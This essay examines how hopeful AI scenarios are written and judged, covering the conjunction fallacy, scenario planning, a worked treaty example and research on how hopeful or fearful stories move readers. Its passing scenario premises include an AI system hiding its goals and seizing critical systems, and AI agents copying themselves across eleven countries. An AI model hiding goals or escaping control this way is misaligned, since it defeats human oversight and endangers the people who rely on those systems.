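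A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objects that this question makes little sense when leaders act on ego or whim. The reader cites Donald Trump's tariffs and suggests that American policy would shift enormously if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, even though the country's interests hadn't changed. The reply is that the question is only a sanity check, and that a plan that needs a president to behave irrationally may still work, but its author should argue that he is likely to do so in the way the plan requires.

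This is a reasonable answer, but the objection creates a second problem for hopeful scenarios. An author can't count on an erratic leader to act wisely, and also has to expect that one will eventually act foolishly. If each American presidential term had a 10% chance of bringing in somebody who would abandon a treaty whatever the consequences, the chance of this happening at least once in five terms would be 41%. Even a treaty that every member has good reasons to keep may therefore need a way to survive a few years without one of them.

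Authors who know how they want a scenario to end can miss moves that would tempt its actors. One remedy is to have other people play those actors. The AI Futures Project runs exercises in which each participant pursues the goals of a particular government, company or AI system, and finds that the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) considers workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI's future, provided they are realistic. He contrasts them with novels and films, whose creators have to entertain and are rarely held accountable for misleading people about the future.

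An author working alone can at least ask "what if" questions. The project suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took longer to arrive and China had time to build its own supply of chips.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

A scenario needs detail before it can be scrutinized, but detail has a serious drawback. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations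 that year.

The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. These estimates can't both be right. The suspension happens whenever both events happen, so the two together can't be more likely than the suspension by itself. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

The forecasters did the same with oil. They put the chance of a 30% fall in American consumption at 0.22%, but the chance of a dramatic rise in prices followed by the same fall at 0.36%. Canadian students thought that a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned over 1,000 people was more likely than a flood that deadly anywhere in North America. In each case the extra detail supplied a cause. People find it natural to judge how likely a flood is after an earthquake, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this higher probability raises their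 estimate for the earthquake and flood together.

The forecasters can be partly defended, since each saw only one version and so never contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a way for relations to break down that the other group had overlooked. In that case 0.14% was too low, and 0.47% may have been sensible. A hopeful scenario can help readers in the same way. Someone who thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving superintelligence could reasonably become more hopeful after reading about a route they hadn't considered. But they should then raise their estimate that humanity survives by any route, and give the particular story they read a lower probability than that.

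A small change in the question can make the mistake much rarer. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 65% of students gave a higher estimate for the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and were over 55 than for the percentage who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when also asked how many of the 100 were over 55. Readers can test a scenario in the same way by imagining 100 worlds that start from today. They can estimate in how many an AI accident leads to talks between Washington and Beijing, and in how many of those the talks produce a treaty.

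Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, propose a broader explanation: people often judge how likely an outcome is by imagining how events might unfold and noticing how easily they lead to it. They asked students about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men had expected to miss their flights, and both did, but 96% of the students thought the second man would be more upset. Kahneman and Tversky argue that this is because it is easier to imagine him catching his plane.

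People who judge scenarios this way will make predictable mistakes. Kahneman and Tversky noticed informally that a story's plausibility seems to depend much more on its least plausible step than on the number of steps, so twelve plausible steps may convince people about as well as three. They also suspected that people prefer stories with dramatic turning points and underestimate slow changes. They offered these as hypotheses because there was little research yet. If they were right, writers of hopeful scenarios will tend to describe a terrifying accident and a summit, even if twenty years of gradual work on computer security would be more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

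Writing a scenario in painstaking detail can also lead its author to think it more likely than scenarios they haven't written, the AI Futures Project warns. The narrative form makes this worse by hiding the author's doubts, since it is awkward to write in a story that the United States nationalises AGI with 38% probability. The project recommends using footnotes to show which parts the author is sure of, getting outside reviewers, and writing several scenarios that start or branch differently.

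### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can correct for the persuasiveness of its story. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only a 26% chance. Each step would need a chance of about 89% for the whole scenario to reach 50%.

Routes work the other way. Suppose there are three independent ways to get past misaligned AI, and each has only a 20% chance of working. Humanity fails only if all three fail, so its chance of survival is

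1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.49

or 49%. None of the three would make a convincing scenario on its own, but together they offer nearly twice the chance of the six-step story. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect outcomes like this, which can come about in many unlikely ways. They were worried mostly about failure, because a plan usually succeeds in one way and can fail in hundreds. The same neglect could make a reader too gloomy if they reject every hopeful scenario separately and never add up what is left.

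The routes have to be independent, though, and they rarely are. Suppose all three depend on governments taking the danger seriously, which has a 50% chance, and each then has a 40% chance of working. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 39%, down from 49% if they were independent. If some further condition made all three work or fail together, the extra routes would not raise the chance of survival.

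Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps can also mislead, by making the plan look less likely to succeed than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But a candidate who has got through five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so an even chance at the sixth was probably too low.

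The steps of a treaty are related in a similar way. Suppose the governments involved are equally likely to be competent or not, and each of the treaty's six steps has a 95% chance of success if they are and a 65% chance if they aren't. Each step then has an 80% chance overall. The chance that all six succeed is 41%, higher than the 26% we would get by treating the steps as independent, because early successes are evidence that the governments are competent.

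A critic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Few people like to say they are more than 95% sure of anything, and thirty steps at 95% each give a combined probability of only 21%. A list of necessary steps also usually leaves out what people might try when one fails, such as holding talks in Singapore a year after talks in Geneva collapse. A careful reader can estimate the probability of the outcome once as a whole and once step by step, and if the two estimates are far apart, look for the steps responsible.

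### Testing a policy in several futures

Scenario scrutiny tests a proposal in a world that its supporters consider plausible, while scenario planning tests it in several worlds, including some they would rather not think about. In a forum post, the research group Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning because neither AI experts nor trained forecasters have predicted AI reliably. A government can use it to find out which of its policies would work in most of the scenarios, even if it can't tell which future is coming.

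The Government Office for Science wrote the five stories in *AI Scenarios 2030* for this purpose. They differ in how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it takes, and how well governments cooperate. Officials are supposed to test a policy against all five and note where it fails and who gets hurt. The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the three with highly capable AI to see where the health and care system would come under most strain.

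A treaty that limits training in large data centres would face different problems in different scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and AI does less harm than people expected. The treaty might be easy to keep, but voters would wonder why they were paying for it. In "Open Frontier", leading companies in many countries compete, and anybody can download a model almost as good as the best. Inspectors would have far more places to watch, and the treaty could do little about models that people already had. In "Take-Off", the United States and China are in an arms race by 2030, and the leading American system has hidden its goals and gained control over critical systems. A limit on new training would come too late by then.

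To succeed, the treaty has to come early and offer voters something even if the danger turns out to be smaller than its authors fear. Someone who wrote only the story in which it succeeds might never discover either condition.

The office also recommends testing plans against shocks by asking what happens if a policy officials trust doesn't work, a trend they rely on stops, or something they have ruled out happens anyway. Its example of something nobody expects is worldwide agreement on AI safety standards.

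Its third exercise, backcasting, comes closest to writing a hopeful scenario. Officials choose the future they want and work backwards from 2030 to today, separating what the United Kingdom controls from what it can only influence. That distinction would improve many hopeful scenarios, which often describe decisions that people outside the intended readers' country will make.

No set of scenarios can cover every possible future, so researchers have to choose, and they don't choose only by likelihood. Convergence Analysis describes an academic study with fourteen features of the future, each with several possible values, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. For *Advanced AI*, a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI has automated AI research. These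 have 512 combinations of answers. In its account of the method, CFG explains that the team discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. The team left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered those futures unlikely. The fact that few official scenarios end well is therefore not evidence about the odds of a good outcome.

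### A checklist for hopeful history

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind that often appears near the beginning of a hopeful scenario.

> In the early 2030s, a frightening accident alerted the world to the danger of uncontrolled AI. The great powers put their rivalry aside and signed a treaty. Strong international oversight kept AI safe, and by 2045 humanity enjoyed a golden age of health and abundance.

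Six questions expose most of what is missing:

- Who acted?
- Why did they act then?
- What did it cost them?
- Who could cheat?
- How would anyone catch them?
- Why did it last?

The paragraph doesn't properly answer any of these questions. "The world" can't sign a treaty, and "the great powers" might mean two governments or nine. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post argues that many scenarios fail on this point because nobody in them has the authority to do what the story requires. The accident explains the treaty's timing only if it differed from earlier accidents that changed nothing. Nobody seems to have given up anything for the treaty, so it is hard to see why the parties hadn't signed it years before. The only reference to cheats and inspectors is the phrase "strong international oversight", which describes neither. The golden age might help the treaty last, or it might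 make people forget why they needed it.

The author might rewrite the paragraph like this.

> In 2028 the American and Chinese governments each pay for equipment that records what large data centres compute, mainly because neither trusts its own companies. In March 2031 an American company's AI agents copy themselves onto rented chips in eleven countries, including China. Engineers need sixteen days to remove them, and hospitals in Ohio and Guangdong lose their patients' records. Neither president can blame the other's army, and both now have equipment that can check whether a promise is kept. That autumn they agree to limit the size of training runs. American companies write off $200 billion spent preparing for larger ones. China lets foreign inspectors into its biggest data centres, and in return Washington sells its newest chips to any data centre that accepts inspection. American chipmakers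 have wanted the Chinese market back for years, and officials in Washington prefer counting chips to chasing smugglers. Either army could still hide a project, and a company could disguise training as customer service, so inspectors compare chip sales with electricity bills, rerun random samples of the recorded computations, and pay large rewards to informants. In 2034 an engineer in Texas reports her employer, and the government shuts the company's largest data centre for a year. In 2037 a new American president, who has promised to leave the treaty, stays in because leaving would cost the chipmakers a third of their sales. In 2045 the limit is still in force, and the AI systems it allows have halved deaths from cancer.

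This version answers all six questions, and a critic can now dispute the answers. One of the project's "what if" questions reveals a weakness. If China can make equally good chips by 2037, American chips are no longer a reason for it to stay. The author could fix this by having both countries sell chips only to inspected data centres, so that Chinese factories would also lose customers if their government left.

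The last answer is incomplete in another way. Convergence Analysis argues that a good account of how humanity avoids catastrophe should show the risk continuing to fall. In the story, the treaty holds the risk down for fourteen years, but nobody has solved alignment. The author needs to add either a paragraph about what researchers did in that time or a reason to think the limit could last for centuries.

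The rewritten story is also less likely than the original. Any successful treaty that followed an accident in the early 2030s would fit the original, but the rewrite also requires the details about Ohio, Guangdong and a president who changes his mind to be true. Readers will probably still find the rewrite more convincing, as the forecasters in Istanbul did with the more detailed scenario about Poland.

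In *Burdensome Details*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking where each detail in a futurist's story came from. It also helps to ask what would change if the detail were different. The outcome would be the same if the engineer lived in Oregon or the agents reached nine countries instead of eleven. But if the recording equipment arrived in 2033 instead of 2028, the two presidents would have no way to check each other's promises in the autumn of 2031, when they are frightened enough to make them. A critic who wants to know whether the story could happen should therefore start by asking who would pay for that equipment before the accident.

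## What do hopeful scenarios do to their readers?

Most readers of a hopeful scenario won't ask about practical details such as who paid for the inspectors' equipment. They may enjoy the story or believe it, and some might then act on it. The Future of Life Institute intended its contest partly to counter dystopias, and people who write hopeful visions often claim that these motivate readers while dystopias paralyse them.

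The claim doesn't distinguish between believing a scenario, liking it and acting on it. A reader can find *AI 2027* convincing and hate it, or love the world of *Deep Utopia* without thinking it will ever exist, and in either case may do nothing differently. An author who wants governments to inspect data centres needs readers to act, but most of the studies measured something short of action.

### Daydreams that sap effort

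The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has found that people who have pleasant daydreams about the future are often less successful in achieving what they imagine. In a study she and Doris Mayer published in 2002, students with a crush on somebody wrote down their fantasies about how things might go. The more positive the fantasies, the less likely the students were to be in a relationship with that person five months later. But in the same research, people who thought they were likely to succeed tended to do better.

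*Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments on American students that tested whether the daydreams were a cause. In the first, 164 women imagined looking wonderful in high-heeled shoes, and half then questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, fell by about 1.7 points in the purely positive group and rose by 0.2 in the group that questioned the shoes. The difference was tiny, and the type of fantasy explained only 2.4% of the variation.

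Another experiment followed students for a week. Some imagined that everything in the coming week would go really well, while others wrote down their thoughts about it. The positive group felt less energetic straight after the exercise and later reported getting less done, by about 0.6 standard deviations. With a gap that size, the average person in the other group got more done than about 73% of the positive group. The result only just reached statistical significance, and nine of the 49 students dropped out, six of them from the positive group, so the finding is tentative.

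Among students who weren't told to be positive, 95% wrote about a problem or a doubt that the week would be wonderful, compared with 44% of the positive group. People seem to think about obstacles by default, and the instruction to imagine an ideal future got many of them to stop. A scenario that skips from 2026 to a splendid 2045 may also stop readers from thinking about obstacles.

### Pairing the wish with its obstacle

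Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which you imagine the future you want and then the main obstacle to it in your present life. Someone who wants to get fit might picture running easily through a park, and then picture the sofa they sink into after work. According to *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change*, a review of this research, the exercise strengthens the mental link between the obstacle and the action that would overcome it. Researchers often add an if-then plan, such as "if I get home before seven, I'll put on my running shoes before I sit down".

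*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 results from 15,907 people who used both techniques. On average, the techniques improved people's progress towards their goals by about a third of a standard deviation. The improvement was 0.47 standard deviations when an experimenter guided people through the exercise and 0.28 when they worked from a document, which is closer to reading a story. The true effects are probably smaller, because failed studies appear to have gone unpublished.

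Contrasting can also discourage people. In 2001 Oettingen and two colleagues found that it strengthened commitment among people who expected to succeed and weakened it among those who didn't. This is sensible for personal goals, since it stops people from wasting years on hopeless ones. But in a hopeful scenario, an honest account of the obstacles might energise readers who think a treaty is feasible and persuade gloomier ones to give up, so the author would have to show that success is believable as well as difficult.

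### Imagining a better society

In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues tested whether imagining a better society, which no one can achieve alone, works like daydreaming about a personal goal such as getting fit. They randomly assigned 201 Americans either to describe their own ideal society or to go straight to a questionnaire. Those who had described a utopia were 0.34 standard deviations more willing to volunteer, donate or speak up for social change, and 0.45 standard deviations less satisfied with society as it is. They were no keener on escaping into fantasy than the other group.

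A further experiment on 197 people tested whether it matters if they imagine a utopia before or after describing present society. Participants who imagined a utopia, alone or before describing present society, became more willing to act than those who wrote only about their own day or the society they live in. Those who described present society first did not. With about forty people in each group, this could easily be a fluke. If the result holds up, it is a problem for scenario writers, because a dated story naturally starts in the present and ends in the good future. William Morris reversed this order in *News from Nowhere*, where the narrator sees the happy England before he hears about the civil war.

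Unlike Kappes and Oettingen, Fernando and colleagues found that a purely positive vision was enough to motivate people. They suggest that anyone who pictures an ideal society automatically compares it with the real one. That is plausible, but the results may also differ because the two sets of experiments measured different things. Participants in the utopia experiments only had to say they would volunteer, which is easier than doing it.

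The effect may also depend on the kind of utopia. In *More Than Idyll Speculation*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) describe their own experiments, then unpublished, in which people imagined either a green utopia, where people lived sustainably and everybody had enough, or a high-tech one, where advanced technology satisfied people's desires and made them prosperous. The green utopia made people more willing to work for social change, and those who liked it gave more to an environmental charity. The high-tech utopia had no such effect, even on people who liked it.

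This result is uncomfortable for anyone writing about AI, since most hopeful AI scenarios end in something like the high-tech utopia. Fernando and colleagues suggest that it failed to motivate people because many assume that technology will keep advancing anyway and that experts will do the work, so they see nothing for themselves to do. People were more likely to think that their own actions could make a difference to the green society. Support for an environmental charity was also an odd measure of enthusiasm for a high-tech future, although the high-tech utopia did no better on the other measures.

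### Hope that somebody else will fix it

Surveys about climate change show a similar divide between kinds of hope. In 2013, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked Americans who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful that people could reduce it. The most common answers were that they weren't hopeful (17%) and that they saw other people making an effort (16%).

The researchers turned the answers into a questionnaire for 1,310 people. Some respondents had what they call constructive hope, the belief that people would act and could succeed. Others had false hope, the belief that nobody needs to worry because God, nature or technology will take care of the problem. After allowing for the other attitudes, people one standard deviation higher in constructive hope supported climate policies more strongly, by 0.20 standard deviations, while people one standard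 deviation higher in false hope supported them less strongly, by 0.25.

Doubt also came in two kinds. People who feared that humanity wouldn't do enough were slightly more willing to take political action, while people who thought nothing could be done were much less willing. The most willing were those who hoped that humanity could solve the problem but doubted that it was doing enough.

These are correlations, so people may become hopeful because they are already active. The measure of false hope also overlaps with the measure of policy support, since anyone who agrees that "we don't need to worry" about warming has already partly answered the question about policy. The distinction between the two kinds of hope is still useful for reading scenarios. A story in which a superintelligence arrives, turns out to be kind and fixes everything offers false hope, and gives readers who believe it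 no particular reason to take political action.

### Does fear paralyse people?

Fear does less harm than people who write hopeful visions tend to suppose. The largest review of the question, published by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, combined 127 papers, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Messages that also told people what they could do about the danger had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21), but even fear alone usually helped a little.

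A common explanation is that frightened people can try to control either the danger or the fear. A smoker who reads a leaflet about lung cancer can call a clinic if the leaflet gives a number. Without one, the smoker may find it easier to throw the leaflet away and keep smoking.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether such appeals work. Critics argue that they mostly make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Fear appeals have backfired in some studies. In one experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. The same paper notes that fear seems to work better for something people do once, such as getting a vaccine, than for something they must keep doing. Fear might therefore work better in a scenario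 meant to prompt one vote than in one meant to prompt decades of vigilance.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour is also large for fear appeals. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured what people did, and it found no difference in how many got a tetanus vaccine.

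Another large review, cited in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, offers only weak support for hopeful stories, though advocates of positive messages sometimes point to it. It covered 93 studies and 21,656 people, and found that messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. But the advantage was a correlation of only 0.03, and it came largely from advice on dental care.

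### What happened to readers of climate novels

In *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works of fiction about climate change, most of them bleak. When readers described how a book had made them feel, only 26% of their descriptions were even slightly positive. Readers said they felt helpless, guilty or depressed, and one wondered whether humanity deserved climate change for letting it happen. The positive answers came mostly from readers who admired a resilient character.

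Readers could believe a book without feeling able to act on it. A New York manager who had lived through Hurricane Sandy found a novel about a flooded Manhattan compelling, but concluded that people might not be able to solve the problem. A student in Arizona who knew Phoenix drew a more practical conclusion from a thriller about drought. He thought the city should ration its water and stop spreading, which are decisions that people there could make.

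Most of the books' readers already agreed with them. About 72% were worried about climate change, compared with 57% of a general sample from the same website. Some conservative readers became more sceptical. One called the collapsing Europe of *The Healer* over the top and said the book reinforced her low opinion of politicians who talk about the climate.

Schneider-Mayerson had no control group and relied on what people remembered about their own reactions. He and five colleagues later ran an experiment with two very different short stories. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* announced it in 2020. People who read either story became slightly more concerned about climate change, but the effect had almost disappeared a month later. He concludes in a later essay, summarized in Empirical Ecocriticism's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, that such effects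 tend to be short-lived and that readers need a steady supply of stories.

### How much of this applies to AI?

No published experiment seems to have given people a whole AI scenario, hopeful or frightening, and then checked what they did. The closest are three survey experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. They showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is good evidence that frightening news about AI doesn't simply distract people from its present harms. But a headline takes only seconds to read, and these findings are about what people worried about rather than what they did.

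Some findings from health and climate research probably carry over to AI. People probably need to know what to do about AI, as they do with lung cancer. The effects on readers should also fade over a month, since this happens with most kinds of persuasion.

The effect sizes found for vaccines and the climate probably don't carry over to scenarios about superintelligence. A person can get vaccinated in half an hour but can't sign a treaty with China alone. If fear changes attitudes to vaccines without changing how many people get one, a scenario about superintelligence is presumably even less likely to turn concern into action. Beliefs about AI may also be easier to change than beliefs about the climate, because fewer people have settled views on AI, but a later story could then change them back just as easily.

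Averages could also miss the most important effects. A treaty may depend on a few hundred officials and executives, so a story that leaves 99% of its readers unmoved could still matter if it moves one of them. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, in October 1983, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed the missile treaty with the Soviet Union. The film may not have influenced that decision. In the same diary entry he drew the lesson that America needed a strong deterrent, which he already believed, and much else happened in those four years.

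### Who read AI 2027 and Plan A?

In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the American government could lead a pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He evidently took the scenario seriously, but it hadn't given him a way out of the race it describes. Its dark ending starts with a committee that reasons much as Vance did.

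The scenario also spread far beyond Washington, and a video about it by 80,000 Hours drew millions of views. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that AGI is near, worried that such stories work as marketing for AI companies by making their products look almost unstoppable. Readers also tended to remember the year in the title as a prediction, though Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Any story that gives dates carries this risk, because detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it is.

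*Plan A* offers what Vance was missing, a way for both countries to slow down together. Published reactions to *Plan A* come mostly from journalists, podcasters and people who already follow AI closely, and serving politicians seem to have said little in public. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale, which suggests that readers can find a story attractive without being convinced by it.

A common complaint is that parts of the scenario are too strange for ordinary politicians. A senator might happily support inspections of large data centres but would find it harder to defend a document in which few Americans have jobs and AI systems can overrule the president on nuclear weapons. An opponent could attack the senator by reading out just one of those passages. The reaction of the reader who found *The Healer* ridiculous suggests that the worry is reasonable, because she came away more hostile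 than before.

The AI Futures Project could publish the first few years separately, as a plan for inspections and chip tracking that doesn't mention the late 2030s. This would be easier to support but less honest about where the plan leads, and a senator who later found the rest might feel tricked. It would also remove much of the reason for the inspections, because nobody needs to count every chip if AI will only be a somewhat better search engine. The best compromise is probably a short version for legislators that states the strange parts plainly and links to the full story.

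It is almost impossible to tell whether *Plan A* has caused anything. Since its release, the US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI incidents, and some executives have called for a slower pace. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the same month as the release, and it would have given them reason to worry even if nobody had written a scenario.

### Should the story include the danger?

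On balance, the research supports including the avoided catastrophe in hopeful scenarios. People seem to make more effort when they think about the obstacle as well as the wish. Fear works better when it comes with advice about what to do, and in the climate surveys, the Americans most willing to act politically were both hopeful and worried. Only the utopia experiments suggest that a pleasant vision can motivate people on its own, and they measured intentions within minutes.

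Mentioning the danger isn't enough, though. If the author writes that AI nearly escaped human control in 2031 and that wise leaders then dealt with it, the reader may conclude that wise leaders will deal with the real danger too. The story would do better to show people doing things that a reader could do or demand now, such as an engineer reporting her employer, or a legislator funding inspection equipment three years before anybody needs it. It should also leave success in doubt until those people act.

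*Utopianism and Politics*, a study of seven American and Australian datasets, finds that Americans near either end of the political spectrum think about ideal societies somewhat more than those in the centre. A treaty that has to survive several elections also needs support from centrists. In a hopeful scenario, these readers may care more about a believable account of the inspections than about the golden age that follows.

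Researchers could test all this fairly cheaply by writing three versions of the same story: one with only the good ending, one in which the danger passes by luck, and one in which particular people make sacrifices to avert it. They could ask readers how likely and how attractive the future seems, then count how many had written to a representative or given money to a relevant charity a month later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions would take about 400 readers for each, roughly ten times as many as in each group of the experiment that varied the order of utopia and reality.
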